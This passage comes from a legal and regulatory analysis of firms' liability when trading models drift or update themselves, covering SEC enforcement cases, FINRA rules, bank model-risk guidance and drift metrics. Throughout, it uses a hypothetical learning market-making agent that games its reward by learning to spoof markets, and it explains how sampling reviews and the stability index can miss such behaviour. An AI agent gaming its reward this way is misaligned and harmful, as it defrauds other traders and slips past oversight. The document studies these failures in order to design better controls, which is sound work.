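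When a firm combines many forecasts by giving each one a weight, copying between models gives the copied forecast more weight than the firm intended. Suppose, with invented figures, that a portfolio weights ten models equally. If three of them start to copy a fourth, the fourth model's forecast gets 40 percent of the weight instead of 10 percent. The portfolio then takes larger and more concentrated positions than anyone chose, although each model still seems to be working. The SEC alleges that the real changes similarly affected the amounts, concentrations and frequencies of Two Sigma's trades.

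Some clients' accounts earned about $165 million less than they would have without the changes, and others earned over $400 million more. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and, in January 2025, agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The SEC found that the firm had violated the Advisers Act's antifraud provisions and the compliance rule, and had failed to supervise the employee. Sanjay Wadhwa, the SEC's acting head of enforcement, said, "Doing nothing for years is not the answer." The order also found that Two Sigma had broken a rule that protects whistleblowers.

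The clients gained at least $235 million overall, but this didn't protect the firm. One client's gain does not compensate another for a loss, and even those who gained had paid for a different strategy. A firm that watched only total profit would have seen an improvement, as the owner of the twelve-day market maker would after the flip.

In September 2025, the SEC charged Wu under section 10(b) and section 17(a), and federal prosecutors brought criminal charges on the same day. No court has tested the allegations, and Foley's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) reports that prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive. The charges against the employee depend largely on scienter, whereas for the case against the firm it was enough that Two Sigma knew about the weakness and left it open.

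The SEC treated parameters as part of the model, so it did not help Two Sigma that the code stayed the same. A firm whose agent rewrites its own parameters could expect the same treatment. It would also struggle to claim that it hadn't known about the weakness. Two Sigma's employees had to notice that other people could change the models, whereas a firm that switches on live updating knows from the start that the model will change.

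But a person made the changes at Two Sigma, and much of the case depends on that. The failure-to-supervise finding requires an employee who broke the law, and no employee did so in the example of the twelve-day market maker. Wu's changes were also unauthorized, so the SEC could compare them with what the firm had approved. With a learning agent, whoever approved the update rule has authorized every update in a general way. The SEC would have to argue that the approval was careless because it set no limits on what the agent could learn, which is harder than pointing to a change nobody approved.

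Two Sigma could have solved its problem by restricting write access and comparing the live parameters with the approved ones every night, treating any difference as a warning. This would not work for a learning agent, because the program that writes the parameters has to keep its access and there would be a difference every night. The firm needs to decide in advance how large a difference it will accept, or test the agent's behaviour instead of its parameters.

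### A hidden error and an outdated description

The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) concerns a coding mistake. AXA Rosenberg's model had a component that estimated risks and an optimizer that used the estimates to choose a portfolio. In April 2007 the firm released a new risk component. Some of its estimates reached the optimizer as decimals and others as percentages, and two programmers failed to convert them to the same scale. A risk of 5 percent sent as 0.05 and read as 0.05 percent would look a hundred times smaller. As a result, the model largely ignored risks common to many shares, such as exposure to one industry. The firm had run simulations before the release, but they didn't reveal the error, and nobody independent had checked the programmers' work.

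An employee found the mistake in June 2009 and wanted to fix it immediately. A senior official told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet and wait for the next version. Clients were already complaining that they had too much money in certain industries, and the firm blamed market volatility. The firm corrected the error between September and November 2009 but did not tell clients until April 2010, two weeks after SEC examiners arrived. The error affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios and cost clients $216.8 million.

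The SEC did not treat the coding error as a fraud. According to the order, the advisers breached their fiduciary duty by "concealing and delaying to fix the error", which they could do only once someone had found it. For the two years before the discovery, the SEC relied on the compliance rule, because the firm lacked adequate procedures for developing, testing and changing the model. This division is useful for a system that drifts, where the case is about whether the firm had reasonable checks before anyone knew of the problem, and how quickly it corrected the problem and told its clients once someone did.

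The compensation went further than this division suggests, because the firm and its affiliates agreed to repay losses for the whole period of the error, including the months before anyone noticed it. They also paid a $25 million penalty. A settlement can include money that a court might not have awarded, so this one is weak evidence that a firm owes clients for losses from an error it couldn't have known about.

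The SEC (2011) later charged co-founder Barr Rosenberg, who had designed the model, with securities fraud for concealing the error. Courthouse News' *SEC Whacks Quant* reports that Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry.

Betterment, a robo-adviser that manages clients' portfolios automatically, offered a service called tax-loss harvesting. Its software looked for investments that had lost value, sold them so that clients could deduct the losses from taxable gains, and bought similar ones. Betterment said that it scanned accounts every day. In January 2016, it began scanning each account every second trading day because of limits on trading volume, but some of its marketing still described daily scans in April 2019.

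According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), the change cost about 25,000 clients roughly $1.9 million in potential tax benefits. Clients who combined Betterment's portfolio with another manager's lost about another $1 million because of restrictions the company hadn't explained. Two coding errors switched the service off for about 760 accounts whose owners had asked for it, which cost them another $1.1 million. Betterment discovered each error only because someone outside the company asked about it, and one had lasted nearly three years.

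Betterment committed a violation because its description of the service was no longer true. The SEC did not object to scanning every second day, which was a legitimate engineering decision. In July 2017 the company adopted a policy that required its chief compliance officer, or a delegate, to consider whether a software change called for new disclosures. The old claims remained for almost two more years, partly because engineers had no reliable way to tell the compliance staff what they had changed. Betterment paid a $9 million penalty for violating section 206(2), the compliance rule and a record-keeping rule.

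A drifting model can make a firm's statements false in the same way, and with less warning. Suppose an adviser states in its brochure that its model keeps any one industry below 20 percent of a portfolio. If the model learns from live results to favor 30 percent because it earns more, the brochure becomes inaccurate as soon as a portfolio reaches 20 percent, even though nobody has edited the brochure or the code. Betterment's engineers knew that the service had changed, but here the compliance staff would need to compare portfolios with the brochure to find out.

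Many advisers have so far disclosed little about AI that a later change could make false. *RIAs flag AI risk in Form ADV* (Green, 2026) reports on a study of 388 of the brochures that US advisers must give to clients. Only 23.7 percent disclosed any use of AI, while 27.6 percent mentioned AI as a risk. A general warning that models may change will not help much if the firm already knows that its own model has changed, because the warning presents something that has happened as only a possibility.

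### What a broker must check

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires every brokerage firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA's own rules. FINRA can discipline a firm for a poor system even if none of its trades broke another rule. FINRA doesn't have to show that an employee broke a rule, so Rule 3110 avoids the main gap in section 203(e)(6).

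FINRA's *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices*, a 2015 regulatory notice, applies Rule 3110 to trading algorithms. It suggests that firms track and approve new code and material changes to existing code, have someone other than the developers test them, and start with a small pilot. It also suggests that firms keep old versions, watch a new algorithm closely in real time, and be able to switch it off in a few steps.

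Most of these practices begin when somebody changes the code. The twelve-day market maker would get its pilot, independent test and closer scrutiny in the first week, when it was still quoting normally. The flip on day 12 involves no new code, so it would not restart the change procedure. The firm would depend on a different part of the notice, which says that supervision continues after release and recommends alerts for "unintended results". For a learning system, these alerts have to catch most of the problems that approvals would catch in conventional software.

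Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule in force since 2020, requires brokers to use reasonable diligence, care and skill each time they make a recommendation to an ordinary customer. They must also have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest. Suppose a vendor's update raises the share of stocks that a tool recommends for cautious retirees from 40 percent to 65 percent. The broker can't justify the new advice with a test report on the old version. But a broker generally has no duty to keep monitoring an account unless it has agreed to, so it might owe nothing further to a customer who bought the right portfolio a year earlier. An adviser managing that customer's account would have a continuing duty.

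Brokers that send orders to an exchange must also comply with the Market Access Rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5. They need automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look wrong because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. They also need controls reasonably designed to ensure compliance with other regulatory requirements. Each broker must review all these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

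The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) was about these controls. Knight was a large broker whose router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to this function that an order was complete, without retesting the function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace the old function, and the new code was activated by the same marker on incoming orders. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight did not require anyone to check it.

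On the morning of August 1, seven servers correctly handled orders with the marker, but the eighth started the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough. Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Its staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old function there too.

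This failure resembles data drift more than a typical software error. The program on the eighth server had not changed in the previous week, but it became dangerous because the orders reaching it had. Testing that server in July with that month's orders would have found nothing wrong.

The SEC focused on the missing controls. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it. It had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and its staff generally did not read such messages. According to NYU SEED's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the firm agreed to pay $12 million.

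Similar controls might not stop the twelve-day market maker. Its large orders are within normal limits on price and size, and it cancels them before they use much capital. The part of the rule about regulatory requirements is more relevant because it covers the ban on spoofing. A broker would need software that checks for the order pattern that helped convict Coscia.

### What made the firms liable

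None of the four firms had to pay simply because its software went wrong. The table shows what failed and when someone at each firm knew about it or had the information available, and compares the losses with the penalties.

| Case | What failed | Knowledge inside the firm | Loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Sigma | Too many people could change live parameters | Weakness known by March 2019, fixed in August 2023 | About $165 million, to some clients | $90 million |
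| AXA Rosenberg | Optimizer misread the scale of risk estimates | Error found in June 2009, clients told in April 2010 | $216.8 million, to clients | $25 million |
| Betterment | Service no longer matched its description | Engineers knew of the new scanning schedule from January 2016 | About $4 million in potential tax benefits, to clients | $9 million |
| Knight Capital | One server missed an update | 97 unread emails on the morning of the failure | Over $460 million, to the firm itself | $12 million |

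The Two Sigma case was mainly about a known weakness, and the AXA Rosenberg and Betterment cases were mainly about silence towards clients. Knight is the only case that rests entirely on missing or inadequate controls, so it is the closest to the situation where a system drifts before anyone notices. It also shows that a regulator can act without proving that a particular employee understood the problem. Missing procedures were also part of the other three cases, under the compliance rule.

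The penalties weren't proportional to the losses. Betterment paid more than twice what its clients lost, while Knight paid less than 3 percent of its own loss. AXA Rosenberg's penalty was about 12 percent of its clients' losses, but it also repaid those losses in full. A firm can't estimate what it would owe for drift from the damage alone, because how long it knew about the problem and what it told people seem to matter at least as much.

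Knight already had a warning in 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send faulty orders, and the SEC criticized it for this. A firm that catches its agent spoofing and blocks only the exact pattern it found could face the same criticism, because an agent with the same reward may find a slightly different one.

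All four firms settled, so no court decided whether the SEC's view of reasonable care was right. The orders were also written with hindsight. In 2013, the SEC could point to Knight's lack of a second technician because the failure had already happened, but a firm must choose among thousands of possible checks before it knows which one will matter.

Courts have a rough way to think about that choice. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is careless if

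B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the resulting loss. If a second technician's check cost Knight $200, it would have been worth making as long as it prevented a $460 million failure more than once in 2.3 million installations. The SEC doesn't use this formula in its orders, but the comparison helps to explain why Knight's omission looks unreasonable even without hindsight. The probability is much harder to estimate for a learning agent, though the spoofing experiments suggest that it isn't negligible.

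### What regulators have said about AI agents

The *GenAI* section of FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) comes somewhat closer to the problem of drift. It mentions "concept drifts" caused by outdated training data and recommends continuous monitoring of a model's prompts and outputs. It also suggests recording which version of a model was in use and when, which would help a firm whose vendor replaces a model without notice. FINRA warns that a badly designed reward could lead an AI agent to make decisions that hurt investors or markets, which is the problem with the twelve-day market maker.

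FINRA published its 2027 report on December 7, 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) states that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warns that agents can drift beyond their intended scope. It suggests safeguards including detailed logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. The access restriction is much stricter than anything in the 2015 notice and would rule out the trade execution agents that Ruppert listed in January 2026. Firms may depart from these suggestions because they are not rules, but if a firm does so and its agent causes harm, FINRA will probably want to know why the firm didn't follow them.

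The SEC has given advisers less detail. In 2023 it proposed rules on conflicts of interest when firms use predictive technology with investors. Proskauer's *Risk #3* (2026) notes that the SEC has since withdrawn them, but that AI remains a supervisory priority. In a February 2026 speech on AI, the director of the SEC's investment management division suggested that agents could one day talk to ordinary investors about a fund's disclosure documents (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Floats Using AI In Adviser-Retail Investor Chats*). A summary by Charltons Quantum adds that using AI does not dilute an adviser's fiduciary duties. In October the division's director told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

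Such remarks suggest what the SEC expects, but staff statements have no legal force, according to the SEC's release on proxy voting. The SEC's examiners may have more practical influence. AltsWire's *SEC Division of Examinations Unveils 2026 Priorities* says they planned to check whether firms' claims about AI were accurate and whether firms had adequate policies to supervise it. InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) reports that examiners are asking how firms train and supervise employees who use AI. A firm's written answers record what it thought was adequate, and the SEC can later compare them with what the firm did.

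Firms can't defend themselves by showing that their competitors do no better. Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, says that few firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still found the tugs unfit for the voyage, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. Saving a learning agent's parameters every night and testing its behaviour each week could be comparable precautions.

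### Harm without a breach

Reasonable care doesn't require perfect results. FINRA accepts in its 2015 notice that a reasonable program will not foresee every failure or prevent every undesirable consequence. A firm's liability can depend on seemingly minor details of its monitoring.

Suppose the market maker goes through 1,000 order sequences a day, and an analyst reviews a random 2 percent of them. The chance that the analyst's sample includes at least one of the agent's eleven attempts from before the flip is

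1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20

The analyst has an 80% chance of seeing nothing suspicious before day 12. If the agent then spoofs in 400 of the 1,000 sequences each day, the sample is almost certain to include several spoofed sequences on the first day. An automatic search for the same pattern could have found all eleven early attempts. A regulator might argue that relying on sampling was careless, because the search was easy to run and spoofing was a known risk of such agents. The firm would reply that a few isolated cancellations a week look like ordinary trading, and that its method caught the problem within a day of the agent starting to spoof heavily.

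Suppose the firm wins this argument. It had tested the agent in a simulated market that reacts to orders, limited the size of the agent's orders, and had staff ready to switch it off. The analyst spots the spoofing on the evening of day 12, and the manager stops the agent before the next morning. Under the rules based on reasonable care, the firm has met its duty and owes nothing to the other traders, who have lost $200,000. It may even keep its profit from that day, since no one has shown a violation that would let a regulator take it.

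Even if the firm had been careless, the traders would struggle to recover their money. An adviser owes duties to its clients, not to strangers on the other side of a trade, and many state courts reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between people who have no contract or other special relationship. Clients themselves have limited rights under the Advisers Act. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that they can ask a court to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and return their fees, but can't sue for damages under section 206. For damages, they would have to rely on state law or their contract, and usually prove carelessness or a broken promise. In practice, the clients of Two Sigma and AXA Rosenberg got their money back because the firms repaid it, in one case as part of a settlement with the SEC.

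## Model risk management as a measure of care

To apply Learned Hand's formula, which weighs a precaution against the harm it would prevent, a court must first know which precautions a competent firm would have considered. For financial models, the best-known US list comes from bank supervisors. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, shaped how large US banks test and monitor their models. The supervisors rescinded it on April 17, 2026. Its replacement is shorter and less strict, and it leaves out some of the systems most likely to change after release.

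### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The market maker in the twelve-day example fits this definition fairly well, because its Q values are estimates.

The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can get a model changed. The agencies thought these people needed incentives to find faults, so their pay should not depend on the model's release. They also needed the technical competence to understand the model and enough influence for managers to act on what they found. The agencies did not expect the model's users to do this job alone, because users are less likely to question a result that favours them. The desk that runs the market maker would have less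 reason to question the model after the flip, when the desk's profits rise.

Validation had three parts. In the first, reviewers assessed whether the design was conceptually sound by examining the theory, the data and the developer's tests, and by running the model with a wide range of inputs and parameter values, including extreme ones. In such a run on approval day, a validator who manually raised the market maker's estimate for large, quickly cancelled orders from 0 to 1.1 would have seen the agent start placing them. It makes sense to test a system that learns with the parameters it could reach as well as the ones it has.

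The second part is ongoing monitoring, which starts when the model goes into use and checks that it still works as intended. The third is outcomes analysis, such as backtesting, which compares the model's estimates with what happened. Outcomes analysis works well for a model that forecasts prices or loan defaults, but it could be misleading for the market maker, because the agent's estimates become more accurate as it learns to spoof. On day 0, its estimate for cancelled orders is 0 and the true reward is 1.4. By day 12, the error has shrunk from 1.4 to 0.4.

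The agencies also wanted each bank to keep an inventory of its models, listing each one's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the date of its last update, the people responsible, and how long the bank expected it to remain valid. A business unit would own each model and answer for its use and performance. Separate control staff would manage validation and have the authority to restrict a model. The board was ultimately responsible but could delegate the work to senior managers, and internal auditors would check whether the arrangement worked. In a dispute over drift, these records would help show who should have noticed the change.

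### What counted as a change

The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that "Material changes to models should also be subject to validation." Later in the document, they applied this to "Material changes in model structure or technique, and all model redevelopment", and called for validation before the bank implemented them. The agencies did not define "material".

A new version of a model with different inputs or a different algorithm clearly falls under that passage. The flip on day 12 probably doesn't, because the market maker has the same structure and uses the same technique as on day 0, and only one number has moved. A bank could argue that the change requiring validation was switching on live learning, and that it validated the agent then.

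Another sentence in the agencies' 2011 guidance is harder for the bank to follow. When a model's results consistently fall outside the bank's limits, the agencies wanted staff to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop it, and they wanted an independent review of any adjustment or recalibration. An agent that learns from every trade recalibrates itself constantly, and nobody can review each update. The agencies were presumably thinking of a team that refits a model now and then. A bank that wanted to fulfill the sentence's purpose could limit how far the parameters may move, have an independent reviewer approve those limits, and require another review whenever the agent reaches one.

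The agencies also described a useful test for replacement models, in which a bank runs the old and adjusted models side by side and compares both with actual outcomes. If the adjusted model does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the original. This resembles the gate that blocked most of the retrained crypto models described earlier. The test works for weekly retraining, but it works for live updating only if the firm keeps a frozen copy of the approved version.

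Finally, banks were to allow only approved people to change a model's code, and to log every change. Two Sigma had no such restriction on its models' parameters.

### The replacement of April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced its 2011 guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks, joined in issuing it. The table compares the points that matter most for drift.

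| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All those supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Any quantitative method that produces estimates | Complex methods only, excluding generative and agentic AI |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Changes | Validate material changes | Changes affect the timing and type of validation |
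| Monitoring | Detailed list of checks | General check that the model performs as expected |
| Failure to follow | Guidance refers to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism |

Under the new guidance, the timing and frequency of validation depend on several factors, including the "frequency and scope of model changes". This is sensible for a system that learns, since a model that changes every day would seem to need more frequent checks than one that changes every two years. But the agencies set no minimum frequency, and they dropped the separate sentence about validating material changes. A bank that validates a self-updating model once every eighteen months can no longer be judged against a standard of annual review.

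Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists other omissions. The new guidance leaves out the earlier version's fairly detailed discussion of early-warning measures, checks on computer code and side-by-side testing of old and new models. It also puts less weight on validators' independence from the developers. The Federal Reserve now treats the rigour of a review as more important than the organizational structure behind it.

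The newer guidance still covers monitoring, but more briefly. The agencies want banks to check whether a model still performs as expected when products, exposures, activities, clients, the relevance of data, or market conditions change. These changes all happen outside the model, so the passage describes data drift well. The 2011 list was much the same. Neither text has much about a model that itself changes, although the general instruction to check performance is broad enough to cover one.

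Banks below the $30 billion threshold may still find the guidance relevant if they have many complex models or unusual activities. Orrick compares this threshold with an earlier one of $1 billion, which came from the FDIC's decision to adopt the guidance in 2017 and does not appear in the 2011 text. A small bank that rents a trading model from a vendor could now reasonably conclude that the guidance wasn't written for it.

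The agencies also state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism. The difference is probably small, since a footnote in the joint text still allows action over "violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. The promise is not entirely new, since under rules the agencies adopted in 2021, guidance lacks the force of law and examiners may not criticize a bank merely for departing from it.

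The footnote's exception has since narrowed. Under a rule that took effect on November 2, a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so if it continues, or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. In announcing the rule, the OCC (2026) said examiners should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

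As a result, an examiner could more easily criticize a market-making agent that lost large sums than one that learned to spoof profitably. The spoofing agent makes money for the bank, so until a fine or lawsuit looks likely, the examiner would struggle to show a threat to the bank's finances. The examiner would have to rely on the other half of the footnote and identify a violation of law. For spoofing in futures, that again requires proving that somebody intended to cancel the orders.

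Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the regulators to drop their new limits on supervisory criticism. The senator says the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

### Generative and agentic systems

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain covered. A bank that uses an excluded system should still choose suitable controls through its ordinary risk management.

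It is unclear whether the twelve-day market maker counts as "agentic", because the agencies did not define the term. In recent usage it mostly refers to systems built on language models that plan and carry out tasks. The market maker has no language model, but it does choose and place its own orders. The guidance does apply to a model that updates itself from live data and only forecasts prices. So a bank might have more guidance for a forecasting model than for the agent that trades on the forecasts, although the agent can do more damage.

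The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for public information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Almost three months later, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. In the meantime, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an article in American Banker, complained that bankers had to sort out many concerns about agentic AI themselves.

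On November 4, 2026, the OCC published a framework for its examiners, the first federal document to fill part of this gap. The covering bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), uses the Trump administration's new name for AI. The framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 already covers the rest (OCC, 2026). The OCC suggests classifying systems less by technical sophistication than by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank has delegated to them, and the degree of human oversight. A simple agent that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

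Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the parts of the framework that bear on drift. A bank may assess a system before deployment and again after a material change. It may adapt the frequency and independence of its checks to how fast the system changes and whether the system relies on continuously updated models. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. These provisions address the problem of a learning agent more directly than anything in SR 11-7 or SR 26-2.

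Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC set no expectations for banks and does not expect them to assess their own systems against the framework. The framework is also the work of one agency, and state regulators, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, have their own version. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

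Guidance has followed, but for examiners rather than banks. It may still affect what banks do, because a bank that knows an examiner's questions will probably prepare answers. Anonymous sources in The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* say that regulators are asking about guardrails, human oversight and vendors. One of them says AI now comes up in every bank examination. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have suitable tools even without new rules.

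### Measuring drift with the stability index

None of these documents tells a bank exactly how to detect drift. One common measure is the population stability index, which lenders have long used to check whether the people applying for loans still resemble those on whom a credit score was built. It works equally well for a system's outputs. Staff sort the outputs into classes and compare each class's share now with its share at validation. If class i had the share eᵢ at validation and has the share aᵢ now, the index is

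Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a class has grown, both factors are positive, and if it has shrunk, both are negative. Either way their product is positive, so growth in one class can't hide a decline in another. The index is 0 when no share has changed.

Suppose a bank sorts a trading agent's orders by size.

| Order size | Share at validation | Share now | Contribution to the index |
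|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0.00 |
| Large | 20% | 40% | 0.14 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.24 |

Analysts customarily treat an index below 0.1 as stable, one between 0.1 and 0.25 as needing a closer look, and one above 0.25 as a major shift. The agent has doubled its share of large orders, but its index is still just below 0.25. If one more percentage point moved from small orders to large ones, the index would reach 0.27.

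The levels are rules of thumb, and no statute or SEC rule requires a firm to act at 0.25. They are also not adjusted for sample size. With three classes and 100 orders in each period, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.04. With a million orders in each period, an index of 0.01 would be far too large to attribute to chance.

The choice of classes also affects the result. If the bank put medium and large orders in the same class, the index would fall from 0.24 to 0.17, though the agent's behaviour would be the same. A bank can have good reasons to use broad classes, such as a shortage of data. But if staff merged two classes right after seeing the 0.24 reading, a regulator might suspect that they wanted to avoid an alarm.

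A more serious weakness is that a stable mix of outputs can conceal misconduct. If the agent places as many large orders as before but now cancels them all just after its small orders on the other side have filled, the table stays the same and the index is 0. The index could detect spoofing only if its classes described sequences of orders, including each order's side and outcome.

Even with well-chosen classes, the index can miss rare events. Say the bank counts sequences in which the agent places and cancels a large order, and finds one in 1,000 at validation. If the rate rises tenfold, to 10 in 1,000, the index is only 0.02. At 400 in 1,000, the rate used earlier for the market maker after its flip, the index is about 2.6. It would set off an alarm on the first day of heavy spoofing but would probably miss an agent that spoofed ten times a day. The spoofing ban has no exemption for firms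 that spoof rarely, so the bank also needs to search for the specific pattern.

The index would give no warning before the flip either. For the first eleven days, the market maker makes the same single trial each day as it did during validation, so the index stays at 0 while the agent's estimate for cancelled orders climbs. An alert set to go off when that estimate passed 0.5 would do so on day 5, a week before the flip. For a neural network, staff could run each night's version on a fixed set of market situations and record how close it came to choosing a forbidden action.

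Fixed situations also help identify why the index changed. When it rises on live orders, the model may have changed, or an unchanged model may be reacting to a rough market. If the inputs are the same every night, only a change in the model or randomness in its choices can move the result.

The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose the share of small orders falls by five percentage points a month and the share of large orders rises by the same amount. After four months, the shares of small, medium and large orders have gone from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 30, 30 and 40 percent. If the bank compares each month only with the previous one, no monthly index reaches 0.02. A bank that resets its baseline whenever it revalidates a learning model can therefore approve a series of small changes that it would never have approved all at once. It should keep the original baseline alongside the latest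 one.

### The UK and Canada

British and Canadian supervisors have written guidance that covers learning systems more clearly. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The PRA's definition of a model resembles the one in SR 11-7, but the output need not be a number. An order to buy or sell can therefore count as a model's output, and the twelve-day agent would almost certainly be covered.

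The PRA also recognized that some models recalibrate themselves while in use, and expects banks to allow for this in their testing and monitoring. This doesn't settle how much self-adjustment makes a new model, but a UK bank can't easily claim that the guidance covers only fixed models. SS1/23 also calls for a named senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk, which gives regulators someone to question even when nobody chose the strategy a model learned. Under British law, they can discipline a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

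Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on May 1, 2027, and covers insurers and trust companies as well as banks. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods. The supervisor also treats a model's ability to change its own parameters as a reason for closer attention, but SR 26-2 has no such passage.

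These differences could matter to a bank that runs the same trading agent in New York, London and Toronto. A claimant in New York might cite the bank's London procedures as proof that closer checks were practical and affordable. The bank could reply that it adopted those procedures only because a British regulator expected it to.

### Guidance as evidence of negligence

US courts sometimes treat the violation of a safety statute or binding regulation as negligence in itself. Supervisory guidance isn't binding, so this rule doesn't cover it, but a claimant can still offer it as evidence of what a reasonable firm would have done. In *McComish v. DeSoi* (1964), the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed a jury to consider published construction safety codes that had no legal force and to give them whatever weight it thought they deserved.

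Courts have used bank guidance as a measure of care. In *Shames-Yeakel v. Citizens Financial Bank* (2009), a thief used a couple's username and password to take $26,500 from their credit line. Bank supervisors had warned in 2005 that a password alone was inadequate protection for risky online transactions. A federal judge in Illinois relied partly on that guidance when she ruled that a jury could find the bank negligent. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit discussed the same guidance in a case about whether a bank's security was "commercially reasonable", a test in commercial law that resembles reasonable care. The court decided that the security was not commercially reasonable. The bank's software had given several fraudulent transfers very high risk scores, but nobody was monitoring the scores.

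A claimant could make a similar argument about drift. In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC described many of their recommendations as "common industry practice", and common practice is evidence of reasonable care. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the government that the guidance was still "an effective foundation", even for banks adopting AI. A bank that didn't monitor its system after release would therefore struggle to argue that monitoring was unusual or impractical.

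The guidance is also evidence of what firms knew. Since 2011, anyone responsible for a bank's models has been able to read that performance can deteriorate when markets or clients change, and that users tend not to question errors that favour them. If a bank stopped monitoring a self-updating model in May 2026, after the guidance had been rescinded, a claimant could still use the 2011 text to show that the danger was foreseeable.

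The arguments on the other side are also strong. The agencies now say that their guidance contains no enforceable standards, and SR 26-2 repeatedly stresses that appropriate practice varies from bank to bank. This makes it hard to identify a particular step that the bank had to take. Defendants can also argue that, because the guidance excludes agentic AI, no accepted practice existed for their system.

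In *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), the GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. Citing this conclusion won't help claimants much, because the Act defines "rule" broadly enough to include statements that bind nobody.

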